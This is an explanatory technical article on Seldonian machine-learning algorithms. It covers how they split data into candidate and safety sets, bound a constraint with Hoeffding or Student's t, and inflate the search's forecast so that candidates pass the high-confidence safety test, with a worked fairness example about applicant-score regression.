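# Choosing candidate solutions that will pass a high-confidence safety test

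## How a learning algorithm proposes a solution and then tests its safety

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that has at most a small probability of returning an unsafe solution. The user defines "unsafe" and sets the maximum probability. The solution can be a regression line, a classifier or a policy (a rule for making a series of decisions, such as how much insulin to inject before each meal). Seldonian algorithms usually use one part of the data to find a promising solution and the rest to test statistically whether it is safe. If the solution passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF), and the user normally keeps the existing system.

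The framework is named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. It first appeared in a 2017 preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. A revised version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, came out in *Science* in November 2019. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which develops a different kind of statistical guarantee, traces the approach back to work by Thomas and others in 2015 on improving policies with high confidence. Those earlier methods guarded only against a drop in performance, whereas the later framework lets users define undesirable behaviour themselves.

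### An example with two groups

Suppose a company wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a single résumé-quality score. Thomas and colleagues built this example from synthetic data so they could compute the true answer as well as the estimated one. Half the applicants are in group A and half in group B. Aptitude is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but the mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score, x, is the aptitude plus standard normal noise. The company fits a line ŷ = θ₁x + θ₂.

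The worry is a line that predicts too low for one group and too high for the other. The measure is the difference in mean prediction error:

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | group A] − E[ŷ − Y | group B]

d(θ) depends only on the prediction errors, so a line may give group A higher predictions on average and still have d(θ) = 0, since group A does have higher aptitude.

Ordinary least squares does badly here. With unlimited data it converges to the line ŷ = ⅔x, which underrates group A by a third of a point and overrates group B by the same amount. The gap is −0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. It comes from the objective. Because the score is noisy, minimising squared error pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which underrates the group with the higher aptitude. The usual causes don't explain the gap, since the groups are balanced, the aptitude labels are correct, and the algorithm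 is not given anyone's group. More data would not help either.

Something similar happens with real records. When Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams, three standard methods all overrated men relative to women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* gives the gap as about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

### A limit on the algorithm

To rule out such lines the user writes a constraint function g, defined so that a solution is safe when g(θ) ≤ 0. In the applicant example g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where ε is the largest gap the user will tolerate, say 0.1. The designer then has to produce an algorithm a that satisfies

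Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, a(D) is what the algorithm returns when it runs on D, and δ is the accepted probability of failure, say 0.05. The only random thing in the expression is D. If a thousand companies each drew their own sample of applicants and ran the same algorithm, on average no more than fifty of them should end up with a line whose gap exceeds 0.1.

The 95% probability in the inequality applies to the procedure that produces a line, not to any particular line. For this population, d(θ) = 2θ₁ − 2, so a line is safe if its slope is between 0.95 and 1.05 and unsafe otherwise, even though the user doesn't know the formula. The procedure can produce a different line from each draw of the data, and the probability is over those draws.

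The definition of g can also include a probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a tumour classifier counts as safe if it misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. Here δ is the maximum allowed probability that training produces a classifier that misses more than 0.1%. If the user has several constraints, each gets its own δ.

The safety test requires high probability rather than certainty because nobody can be certain from finite data how a model will behave on new cases. As UMass Amherst points out, an algorithm that demanded certainty could never return a solution.

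### From the data to an answer

Say the company has records of 10,000 past applicants. The algorithm first splits them. Thomas and colleagues put 20% into the candidate data and 80% into the safety data, so 2,000 and 8,000 people. (The split is a free choice: the code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60% and calls this arbitrary.)

The algorithm next uses only the candidate data to choose a single candidate solution, θ_c. If it searched only for the most accurate line, it would choose one close to ŷ = ⅔x, which would fail the safety test almost every time. So it also has to predict, from the candidate data, which lines are likely to pass.

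To test the safety of θ_c, the algorithm takes the 8,000 people in the safety data, pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B, and subtracts the group B applicant's prediction error from the group A applicant's. This gives about 4,000 independent numbers Z₁, Z₂, … with expected value d(θ_c). From them the algorithm computes an upper bound U that lies above the true g(θ_c) with probability at least 1 − δ. Because g contains an absolute value, the algorithm bounds both d and −d from above, each with failure probability δ/2, and takes the larger bound. If U ≤ 0 it returns θ_c, and if U > 0 it returns NSF.

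### Two upper bounds

For a mean of n independent samples with the same distribution there are two usual bounds. Write Z̄ for the sample mean and σ̂ for the sample standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = Z̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where b is the width of the interval that contains every possible value of Z. Student's t gives

U = Z̄ + (σ̂ / √n) · t(1 − δ, n − 1)

where t(1 − δ, n − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

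Hoeffding's bound holds for every distribution, provided the user can supply a valid b. The t bound needs no range, but it is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large n, but the approximation may be poor if n is small or the data are very skewed. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its test uses the t bound or a similar approximation. They also object to dropping the "quasi" by declaring that the algorithm is only for normally distributed problems, since real problems are at best approximately normal.

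Hoeffding's bound is more general than the t bound, but much looser. For example, the line ŷ = x has a true gap of zero. If scores and aptitudes all lie between −3 and 3, a prediction error lies between −6 and 6 and a difference of two errors between −12 and 12, so b = 24. The actual standard deviation of Z is only about 1.4. With 4,000 pairs and δ/2 = 0.025 on each side, the t bound adds about 0.04 to the measured gap and Hoeffding's adds about 0.52. If the limit is 0.1, the line will normally pass with the t bound but has no realistic chance of passing with Hoeffding's. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, passing would take about 106,000 pairs with Hoeffding's bound and about 770 with the t bound.

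### Why the search cannot break the guarantee

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the algorithm returns an unsafe solution. Then it didn't return NSF, so U came out at or below zero, while the true g(θ_c) is above zero. In other words the upper bound landed below the quantity it was meant to bound, and a valid bound does that with probability at most δ:

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(g(θ_c) > U) ≤ δ

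*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the downstream effects of classifiers, proves its guarantee this way. So does *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), where the solution is a language model.

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* states that the safety guarantee holds for any method of choosing the candidate, as long as the method never uses the safety data. With the candidate data fixed, the search yields one particular θ_c. The safety data are fresh samples that played no part in choosing it, so the bound is valid for that θ_c, just as it would be for a line somebody had guessed. A bad search therefore wastes the user's time but does not raise the risk of returning an unsafe solution above δ.

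If the search does use the safety data, the last inequality fails. Suppose it can choose among a hundred unsafe solutions, each with a 5% chance of passing on a given data set, and suppose for simplicity that the passes are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is over 99%, and a search that looks for passing solutions will find it. In general, Thomas and colleagues note, the probability of ending up with an unsafe solution can be as large as δ times the number of solutions under consideration, up to 1. This is the multiple comparisons problem. (Within the candidate data the same effect makes the winner look safer than it is, which costs returned solutions but not safety.)

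Two methods keep the bound valid without the independence that the split provides. The preprint's reinforcement learning algorithm takes a short list of l solutions fixed in advance and tests them all on the same data, each at the stricter level δ/l. *SNPL* (2025) presents a method that learns a policy and certifies it on the whole data set. It relies on algorithmic stability, which roughly means that the choice of policy barely depends on any single data point.

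The guarantee assumes that conditions after deployment resemble the data. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users of a language model may rephrase harmful requests to get past it, so that prompts rare in the training data become common. The bound on g then no longer describes the prompts the model receives, and changing δ does not fix this.

### What "No Solution Found" counts as

The first equality in the proof also relies on the convention that NSF counts as safe, so g(NSF) ≤ 0. The 2017 preprint has g(NSF) > 0, which must be a mistake. With that sign, every NSF would count as a violation, yet according to the same passage, an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. The *Science* version has the correct sign, and Weber and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues both set g(NSF) = 0.

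The convention is reasonable when there is an existing system to fall back on. For example, if the algorithm returns NSF for a patient, the patient stays on the doctor's treatment plan. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be usable when a new decision has to be made even if the algorithm returns NSF.

Sometimes NSF is the only right answer because the user's requirements can't all be met. Suppose the company wants the two groups to have similar mean predictions and similar mean errors. The difference in mean predictions is 2θ₁ and the difference in mean errors is 2θ₁ − 2. These differences are always 2 apart, so no line can make both small, and a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF nearly every time.

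### Unsafe returns, returns and quality

An algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies every constraint but is useless, so meeting the constraint can't be the only aim. It helps to distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse. The unsafe-return rate is how often, over repeated draws of the data, the algorithm returns a solution with g above zero. The return rate is how often it returns a solution instead of NSF. Quality is how well the returned solutions perform the actual task, measured in the applicant example by mean squared error.

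The guarantee limits only how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution, measured over all draws, including those that end in NSF. Suppose an algorithm returns a solution on 10% of all draws and an unsafe solution on 4%. It meets δ = 0.05, although 40% of the solutions it returns are unsafe. So when the search rarely proposes a good candidate, the few solutions that pass the safety test deserve less than 95% confidence.

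The applicant example shows how the three conflict. The table gives the chance that each fixed candidate, a line through the origin, passes the t test with 4,000 pairs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The figures are calculated from the distributions above using a normal approximation.

| Slope of candidate | True gap d | g | Chance of passing | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (least squares) | −0.67 | 0.57, unsafe | practically 0 | 0.67 |
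| 0.94 | −0.12 | 0.02, unsafe | 0.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0, just safe | 2.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.97 | −0.06 | −0.04, safe | 45% | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.10, safe | 99% | 1.00 |

A search that maximizes only accuracy among safe lines will move toward the line with slope 0.95, which is the safe line least likely to pass the test. It fails 39 times out of 40. Increasing the slope to 0.97 adds 0.03 to the squared error and raises the chance of passing to nearly one half. Increasing it further to 1.00 adds another 0.06 and makes a pass almost certain.

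More data eases the conflict. Weber and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, the probability that their algorithm returns a solution approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, provided some solution has g strictly below zero. On the student data, the t-based algorithm with a limit of 0.05 on the gap returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, with slightly higher squared error than the standard methods. This is weaker evidence than 43,303 independent runs would be, because each run left out only one student, so all of them used nearly the same data.

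The synthetic applicants give a better picture because Thomas and colleagues could draw new data sets at will. In 200 trials at each size, the version with Hoeffding's bound needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of them, and it never returned an unsafe one. The t version needed about 10,000 and kept its unsafe-return rate below δ. The preprint had reported 500,000 and 1,500 for the same example. The 1,500 figure is hard to reconcile with the test as printed. That many applicants leave 600 pairs for the safety data, so the t bound adds about 0.11 to the measured gap, and this addition alone exceeds the limit.

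According to the table, the line ŷ = x would pass 99% of the time with 10,000 data points. With the same amount of data and the same test, the full algorithm had only just begun to pass more often than not. The user can't know in advance that ŷ = x is the line to propose, but the shortfall comes from the search for a candidate.

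## Why a solution that looks safe can fail the test

The line ŷ = x nearly always passes the applicant test because its true gap is zero, which is 0.1 inside the limit. The search can only estimate true gaps from the candidate data, so it has to leave a margin for errors in those estimates and for an unlucky sample of safety data.

A short calculation shows how much room a candidate needs to pass the test. It assumes a constraint with a single upper limit, normally distributed estimates of g, and a known standard deviation σ that is the same for every candidate. Real problems only approximate these conditions, so the percentages are only illustrative.

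### The margin a candidate needs

Write ĝ_s for the estimate of g from the n_s safety samples, and z for the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 when δ = 0.05. With many samples the t bound is almost the same as

U = ĝ_s + zσ/√n_s

The candidate passes if U ≤ 0, so ĝ_s has to come out at −zσ/√n_s or lower. Since ĝ_s is normal with mean g and standard deviation σ/√n_s,

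Pr(pass) = Φ(−g√n_s/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With n_s = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the test adds a half-width of 0.052 to the estimate. A candidate with g = 0 is safe by definition but passes only 5% of the time. A candidate with g = −0.052 passes half the time, and one with g = −0.104 passes 95% of the time.

A safe solution can fail the test 19 times out of 20 if its g is just below zero. The guarantee requires the test to reject an unsafe candidate with g = 0.0001 about 95% of the time, and a thousand samples cannot distinguish that candidate from a safe one with g = −0.0001.

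Quadrupling the safety data halves the margin a candidate needs, and a stricter δ increases it. For a 95% chance of passing, the margin rises from 0.104 at δ = 0.05 to 0.126 at δ = 0.01.

### Noise in the search's estimate

If the most accurate solution lay well inside the safe region, the search could simply propose it. UMass Amherst notes that predicting the test result from the candidate data, with no extra allowance, can work well when the objective and the constraints are aligned. When they conflict, as in the applicant example, the search tends to overestimate the chance of passing. It keeps giving up safety for accuracy until going any further would change the predicted result from "pass" to "fail".

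Suppose the search requires its own estimate, ĝ_c, plus k half-widths to be at most zero. The number k is the inflation factor, and k = 1 copies the test's own allowance. (The next section covers the values that published algorithms use.) At the stopping point

ĝ_c + kzσ/√n_s = 0

Let e_c be the error in ĝ_c, so that the true g is ĝ_c − e_c, and let e_s be the error in ĝ_s. Substituting these into the test's condition, the candidate passes if

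e_s − e_c ≤ (k − 1)zσ/√n_s

For now, assume that e_c averages zero at the stopping point. The two errors come from separate data, so they are independent and their difference has variance σ²/n_s + σ²/n_c. This gives

Pr(pass) = Φ( (k − 1)z / √(1 + n_s/n_c) )

With k = 1 the chance is 50% for any split of the data. With k = 2 it is about 85% if 40% of the data goes to the search and 60% to the test, and about 77% if the split is 20/80. (A later section deals with the best split.)

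The pass rate drops from 95% to 85% because the search does not hit its target exactly. With n_s = 1,000 and k = 2, the search targets g = −0.104, and a candidate whose true g was −0.104 would pass 95% of the time. But a 40/60 split leaves only 667 samples for the search, so the true g varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.039. A candidate one standard deviation safer than the target gains about 5 percentage points in pass rate, while one that is less safe by the same amount loses almost 30.

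Most of the rejected candidates are safe. With k = 1 and a 40/60 split, about 9% of candidates are unsafe, but half of all candidates fail the test, so at least four out of five of those that fail are safe.

The last formula contains neither σ nor the total amount of data. Ten times as much data reduces both the noise and the margin the search requires by the same factor. With k = 1, a search that always stops at its predicted limit will therefore still fail half the time, however much data the user collects. The return rate approaches 1, as it does in the theorem of Weber and colleagues, only if the candidate's margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

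The same problem arises in sample average approximation, which replaces an unknown expected cost with its average over the data and then optimizes that average. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the chosen solution's true expected cost can exceed its optimized average, and that the probability of this does not vanish as the sample grows. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, make the corresponding point about constraints. If the best solution lies on the true limit, a solution on the estimated limit has a substantial chance of violating the true one, so the search needs a safety margin on top of its estimate.

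UMass Amherst says the over-confidence is probably due to overfitting on the candidate data. Overfitting can only be part of the explanation, because the calculation so far includes none and a search with k = 1 still fails half the time.

### The winner's estimate is too good

The assumption that e_c averages zero is too optimistic. Whether a solution passes the search's filter depends partly on how safe it is and partly on whether a lucky estimate makes it look safer than it is. The more solutions the search compares, the more the winner's estimate is likely to owe to luck. This selection bias is a form of the multiple comparisons problem within the candidate data.

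Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, but picking the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias. An analyst who does this will see an estimated value of 0.85 on average and get zero.

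Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the general result that when a search picks the decision with the lowest average cost over the data, that average is an estimate of the decision's true cost that is on average too low, or at best exactly right. For any decision fixed in advance, the average over the data is an unbiased estimate of the true cost. The lowest average over all decisions can't be above the average for the truly best decision, so its expected value can't be above the best decision's true cost. The true cost of the chosen decision can't be below the best decision's true cost, so the expected estimate can't be above the chosen decision's expected true cost.

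To see what this can do to the chance of passing, suppose that m candidates all have the same true g and that their estimation errors are independent. The search picks the one with the lowest ĝ_c, and this one just meets the rule with k = 2. Let M be the largest of m independent standard normal variables. The winner's estimate is then too low by Mσ/√n_c, and given M,

Pr(pass) = Φ( (k − 1)z − M√(n_s/n_c) )

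For m = 100, M averages 2.51, so with 667 candidate samples the winner looks safer than it is by about 0.097. The rule requires an estimate of −0.104, so the winner's true g is only about −0.007. The table continues the example with n_s = 1,000 and a 40/60 split. Its last column averages over the possible values of M.

| Number of candidates | Average bias of the winner | Average true g of the winner | Chance of passing |
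|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.104 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.033 | −0.071 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.060 | −0.044 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.079 | −0.025 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.097 | −0.007 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.022, unsafe | under 2% |

With 100 candidates, a rule that would otherwise succeed 85% of the time succeeds only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 50% would require an inflation factor of about 2.9. A 20/80 split lowers the chance further because the search's estimates are noisier. With that split and 100 candidates, the winner would be unsafe on average, with g around 0.055, and would pass less than 1% of the time.

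### Why real candidates do better than this

The table is close to a worst case for fixed candidates because only one candidate passes the filter. In a real search, many candidates often pass, and the search picks among them for accuracy. If half of the hundred passed and the choice among them were unrelated to the errors in ĝ_c, the average bias would be 0.8 standard errors instead of 2.5.

Independence is the less realistic assumption. The search evaluates every candidate on the same people, so an unrepresentative sample shifts all the estimates together. In the applicant example, the intercept cancels out, so a line's measured gap is its slope times the average difference in scores, minus the average difference in aptitude. The slopes 0.95 and 1.05 are at opposite ends of the safe range, yet the errors in their measured gaps have a correlation of 0.995. Searching a hundred slopes between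 them therefore adds little chance of a lucky pick compared with evaluating only one.

Large models also resemble each other, though less closely. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.6. The paper also found high similarity among models produced by large automated searches over training settings and network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image data set.

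If every pair of estimation errors has correlation ρ, the average selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 equally safe candidates at 40/60 and k = 2, the chance of passing rises from 10% when ρ = 0 to about 42% when ρ = 0.6, 67% when ρ = 0.9 and 80% when ρ = 0.99. It cannot exceed 85%, because the error all the candidates share remains.

Real candidates also differ in how safe they are, and the larger the true differences, the less luck affects which one looks safest. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values were spaced apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations it is still 0.21, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) to the original 0.22 and 0.05, and they show that the bias fades more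 slowly than first reported.

More data therefore helps more with selection bias than with the noise at the stopping point. As the estimates become more accurate, solutions that are truly worse stop being competitive, and those that remain are close neighbours with nearly the same errors. Iyengar and colleagues find that for a broad class of smooth problems, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. Their result is for an estimated objective rather than an estimated constraint, but the same kind of approximation suggests a bias of the same order here when the model is smooth and has a fixed number of parameters. A line with two parameters and thousands of data points should then pass at close to the 85% rate.

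That is less reassuring for flexible models and small data sets. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports numerical experiments in which the bias fell slowly and could still matter at large sample sizes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe the same failure in an algorithm that learns policies. With few recorded sequences of decisions, the search tended to find a policy that it predicted would perform exceptionally well and pass easily, but that then failed the test. Their remedy, covered in a later section, is to limit how far the search may move from the existing policy.

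### How fast the problem grows with the size of the search

A search may evaluate thousands of solutions, but the damage grows much more slowly than that number. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, work out how much data would make the estimates reliable for all m solutions at once. They require two things to hold together with probability 1 − β: a solution that looks safe exceeds the limit by at most ε, and a solution with a margin of at least ε looks safe. It is enough to have

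n ≥ (2σ²/ε²) ln(2m/β)

With σ = 1 and ε = β = 0.05, one solution needs about 3,000 samples, a hundred need about 6,600, and a million need about 14,000.

The logarithm applies only when the list of solutions doesn't change in response to the data. An optimizer uses each result to choose which solution to try next, so its list does change. Mania and colleagues note that for k models fixed in advance, the error in the estimates is on the order of √(log(k)/n), whereas a simple strategy that exploits earlier results can produce a bias as large as √(k/n). (Here k is the number of models, not the inflation factor.) They give similarity between models as one reason why results on popular benchmarks have not become this biased, despite years of reuse.

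Wang and Ahmed also extend their bound to continuous sets of solutions, but they warn that the sample sizes from such bounds can be overly conservative in practice. Lam and Qian raise the same objection to margins that protect every possible solution at once, because in standard versions the margin grows with the square root of the number of decision variables. A Seldonian algorithm does not need such a margin because it tests only the solution that the search proposes.

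For practical use, Wang and Ahmed propose a method close to the inflated rule. They tighten the constraint during the search, then check the result on a much larger independent sample. In a portfolio problem with 95 stocks, they used 2,000 simulated samples for the search and 50,000 for the check. If a solution failed, they tightened the constraint further and tried again with new samples. New samples are easy to generate by simulation, but the company with 10,000 applicant records can't produce more on demand. It also can't keep testing new candidates on the same safety data at the same δ without weakening the guarantee.

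### When fresh data repeat the error

All these calculations assume that the safety data give an unbiased estimate of g. In the applicant example they do, because the company can compare each prediction with the person's actual aptitude. An unbiased estimate is harder to get for a new policy, because the records contain only the outcomes of the old decisions. One common solution is to train a model to predict the outcomes of the new decisions and use its predictions in the evaluation.

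Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that splitting the data doesn't make this safe. Suppose one model guides the search and a second, trained on separate data, evaluates the result. The two models can make the same mistakes if both are too simple for the problem, or if both pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The search then favours decisions that the first model overrates, and the second overrates them too. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large even though the models are accurate on the historical data.

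They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using a published evaluation method, they still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in studies of real refugee data. They sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

For a Seldonian algorithm, such a bias is more serious than a low return rate. If the safety test relies on a model that underestimates g for the solutions the search prefers, U is no longer a valid upper bound, and the algorithm can return unsafe solutions with probability greater than δ. When the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities, the test can avoid the model by reweighting the recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions. This keeps the estimate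 unbiased but can greatly increase σ, and the margin a candidate needs grows in proportion to σ.

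## Searching with an inflated prediction of the test result

The usual way to find a candidate with enough margin is to predict the upper bound that the safety test would compute for each θ the search considers, and to deliberately inflate that prediction.

### Forecasting the test's bound

For each θ, the algorithm estimates g on the candidate data and takes the mean of the estimates, ĝ_c, and their standard deviation, σ̂_c. It puts both into the test's own formula, together with the size of the safety data, and doubles the second term:

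Û(θ) = ĝ_c + 2 · (σ̂_c / √n_s) · t(1 − δ, n_s − 1)

The search then picks the θ with the best estimated performance among those with Û(θ) ≤ 0. UMass Amherst presents this as its complete simple algorithm.

The sample size is n_s because the search is predicting the result of a test on n_s samples. Using n_c by mistake would make the interval twice as wide as intended with a 20/80 split. The inflation factor of 2 belongs only in the search, because using it in the test would make the algorithm stricter than the user asked for.

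The same method works for other bounds. Thomas and colleagues' 2015 algorithm for learning policies also forecasts a bootstrap bound, which measures the uncertainty of a mean by resampling the data. For each policy it considers, the algorithm draws n_s values from the candidate data with replacement, and repeats this 2,000 times. The t forecast takes much less computation because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation.

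### One example, from the search to the test

In the earlier example of the company with 10,000 applicants, a 20/80 split gives 1,000 pairs for the search and 4,000 for the test. The limit on the gap is 0.1. In the whole population, group A averages 2 points more than group B in both score and aptitude. Suppose the differences in the candidate data happen to be 2.04 for scores and 2.01 for aptitude. A line with slope θ₁ then has a measured gap of 2.04θ₁ − 2.01.

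At a slope of 0.979, the measured gap is −0.013 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1.385. With δ/2 = 0.025 on each side, the t quantile is 1.96, so the forecast half-width is 1.385/√4000 × 1.96 = 0.043, or 0.086 after doubling. Adding the size of the measured gap gives 0.099, just under the limit of 0.1. At a slope of 0.978, the total is just over the limit. Since lower slopes are more accurate, the search stops at 0.979.

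Now suppose the differences in the safety data are 1.99 and 2.00. The table gives the upper bound on the size of the gap for four lines. A line passes if its bound is at most 0.1.

| Slope | Measured gap, candidate data | Forecast bound, not inflated | Forecast bound, doubled width | Bound in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (least squares) | −0.649 | 0.682 | 0.715 | 0.705 |
| 0.957 | −0.058 | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
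| 0.979 | −0.013 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 1.000 | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.118 | 0.054 |

Without inflation, the search would have chosen the slope 0.957, and the algorithm would have returned NSF. With the doubled width, it chooses 0.979, which passes. The first line has a true gap of −0.086 and passes on about 10% of repeated draws of the safety data, while the second has a true gap of −0.042 and passes on about 75%, so the better result isn't just luck. The inflation raises the mean squared error from 0.92 to 0.96.

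The last row shows a drawback of the inflated forecast. The line ŷ = x has no gap in the population, but it seems to favour group A slightly in this candidate sample, so the inflated forecast rules it out.

### What the optimiser sees when the forecast is a fail

Many general-purpose optimisers can maximise a function but can't handle a constraint. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* gets round this by building the constraint into the score:

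- If Û_i(θ) ≤ 0 for every constraint i, the score is the estimated performance, f̂(θ).
- Otherwise the score is −100,000 − Σ max(0, Û_i(θ)).

In the applicant example, f̂ is the negative mean squared error. The constant −100,000 acts as a barrier that places every solution predicted to fail below every solution predicted to pass. The sum ranks the solutions predicted to fail by how far they are from passing.

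The sum matters because the search starts from the least-squares line, which is far from passing. With the constant alone, that line and all its neighbours would score exactly −100,000, so the scores would not show the optimiser which way to move. With the sum, least squares scores −100,000.615 and a slope of 0.9 scores about −100,000.15. The optimiser can therefore follow the rising scores towards steeper lines until it reaches those that should pass, which are scored only on accuracy.

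The constant has to be lower than the performance of any solution the search could encounter, and 100,000 isn't a large squared error in every unit. If a model predicts house prices in dollars and is typically wrong by 50,000, its squared error is 2.5 billion. Its score is then far below the barrier, and the search will favour solutions that are predicted to fail. But if the barrier is very large, an optimiser that stops when the relative improvement is small may stop too early. For example, moving from least squares to a slope of 0.9 changes the score by about five parts in a million. With several constraints the units matter too, since a violation in dollars will far outweigh a violation in probabilities.

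The sum also determines which solution the search picks when none is forecast to pass. With fewer than about 7,700 applicants, the doubled half-width alone exceeds 0.1, so even a line with a measured gap of zero is forecast to fail. The search then picks the line with the smallest forecast bound, whose measured gap is about zero. With 5,000 applicants, that line still passes the test about 41% of the time, because the test's own half-width is only 0.06. An implementation that gave up when no solution was forecast to pass would miss all of these passes. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, which documents a software library for building Seldonian algorithms, describes a search that always proposes a solution, even if the chance of passing is small.

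### Earlier forms of the objective

The 2015 policy algorithm scores policies without a barrier constant. Its user sets a minimum level of performance, and the test computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance. A policy's score is its predicted performance if the forecast of that bound reaches the minimum, and the forecast bound otherwise.

This works without a constant because the objective and the constraint measure the same thing. A candidate predicted to fail scores below the minimum by definition. A candidate predicted to pass is scored by its predicted performance, which should be higher than the lower bound on that performance, and therefore higher than the minimum. Predicted passes aren't strictly guaranteed to outscore predicted fails, since Thomas and colleagues use one estimator for the prediction and another for the bound. The 2015 search also used no inflation.

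The 2017 preprint constrained other quantities, so it needed a real barrier. Its regression algorithm minimises a score. A line predicted to pass the test scores its mean squared error, and any other line scores b² + ub − ε, where b is a limit on the size of a prediction error, ub is the predicted bound on the gap and ε is the user's limit. No mean squared error can exceed b², so the barrier is high enough in any unit and no higher than necessary. The t version is printed with the same b², although b is not among its inputs. RobinHood, a 2019 algorithm that learns decisions such as loan approvals from past records, uses the lowest possible reward as its barrier and subtracts the predicted violations from it.

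The preprint also introduced the inflated prediction. In the Hoeffding version, Thomas and colleagues replace the test's √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with √(ln(1/δ)/n), which widens the interval by a factor of √2. They explain that a prediction that is too low can make the algorithm often return NSF when it could safely have returned a solution. The preprint's general-purpose algorithm uses the t bound and a factor of 2.

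As printed, though, the √2 does not make the forecast wider than the test's interval in the applicant example. The search sets n to the number of people in the safety data, but the test uses the number of pairs. With equal groups there are half as many pairs as people, so the test's half-width is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2 · n_s/2)), where n_s counts people. This equals the forecast with the √2 included. With unequal groups the forecast is too narrow. If only a quarter of the applicants belong to group B, it is 0.71 times the test's half-width. The code behind the experiments may have counted differently.

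RobinHood avoids this problem by rescaling the sample size. It counts the usable estimates from the candidate data and multiplies by n_s/n_c to predict how many the safety data will give. For example, if a constraint concerns only women, and 1,000 of the 4,000 people in the candidate data are women, RobinHood predicts 1,500 estimates from safety data on 6,000 people. It then doubles the interval as well.

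The pseudocode for RobinHood has this ratio, but the accompanying text wrongly inverts it to n_c/n_s. The inverted ratio would predict only 667 women in the safety data, even though that set is larger than the candidate set, and would widen the interval by another factor of 1.5, for a total inflation of 3. If the safety set were the smaller one, the same error would make the predicted interval too narrow.

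### Choosing an optimiser

If the optimiser never finds the region where candidates can pass, the algorithm returns NSF even though good solutions exist.

UMass Amherst's code uses Powell's method, which improves the solution along one direction at a time and needs no derivatives. This works well for fitting a line, which has two parameters, but becomes slow with many parameters. RobinHood's experiments used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws a batch of solutions from a normal distribution, keeps the best, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so the height of the barrier doesn't affect where it searches next.

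The Seldonian Toolkit offers both, along with the Nelder–Mead, conjugate gradient and BFGS methods. The last two follow slopes and assume a smooth function, so they are poorly suited to a score that jumps exactly where the best candidates lie. The library's reference page, *CandidateSelection*, lists the barrier with Powell's method as the default.

The library's alternative is gradient descent with Lagrange multipliers. Write L for the ordinary loss, such as squared error. The search works with

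L(θ) + Σ λ_i Û_i(θ)

where each multiplier λ_i is at least zero and sets the price of violating constraint i. The algorithm changes θ to lower the total and changes λ to raise it. While Û_i is above zero its price keeps rising, and once Û_i is below zero the price falls again. There is no cliff, and one gradient gives a direction for all the parameters at once, which makes the method more practical for large models.

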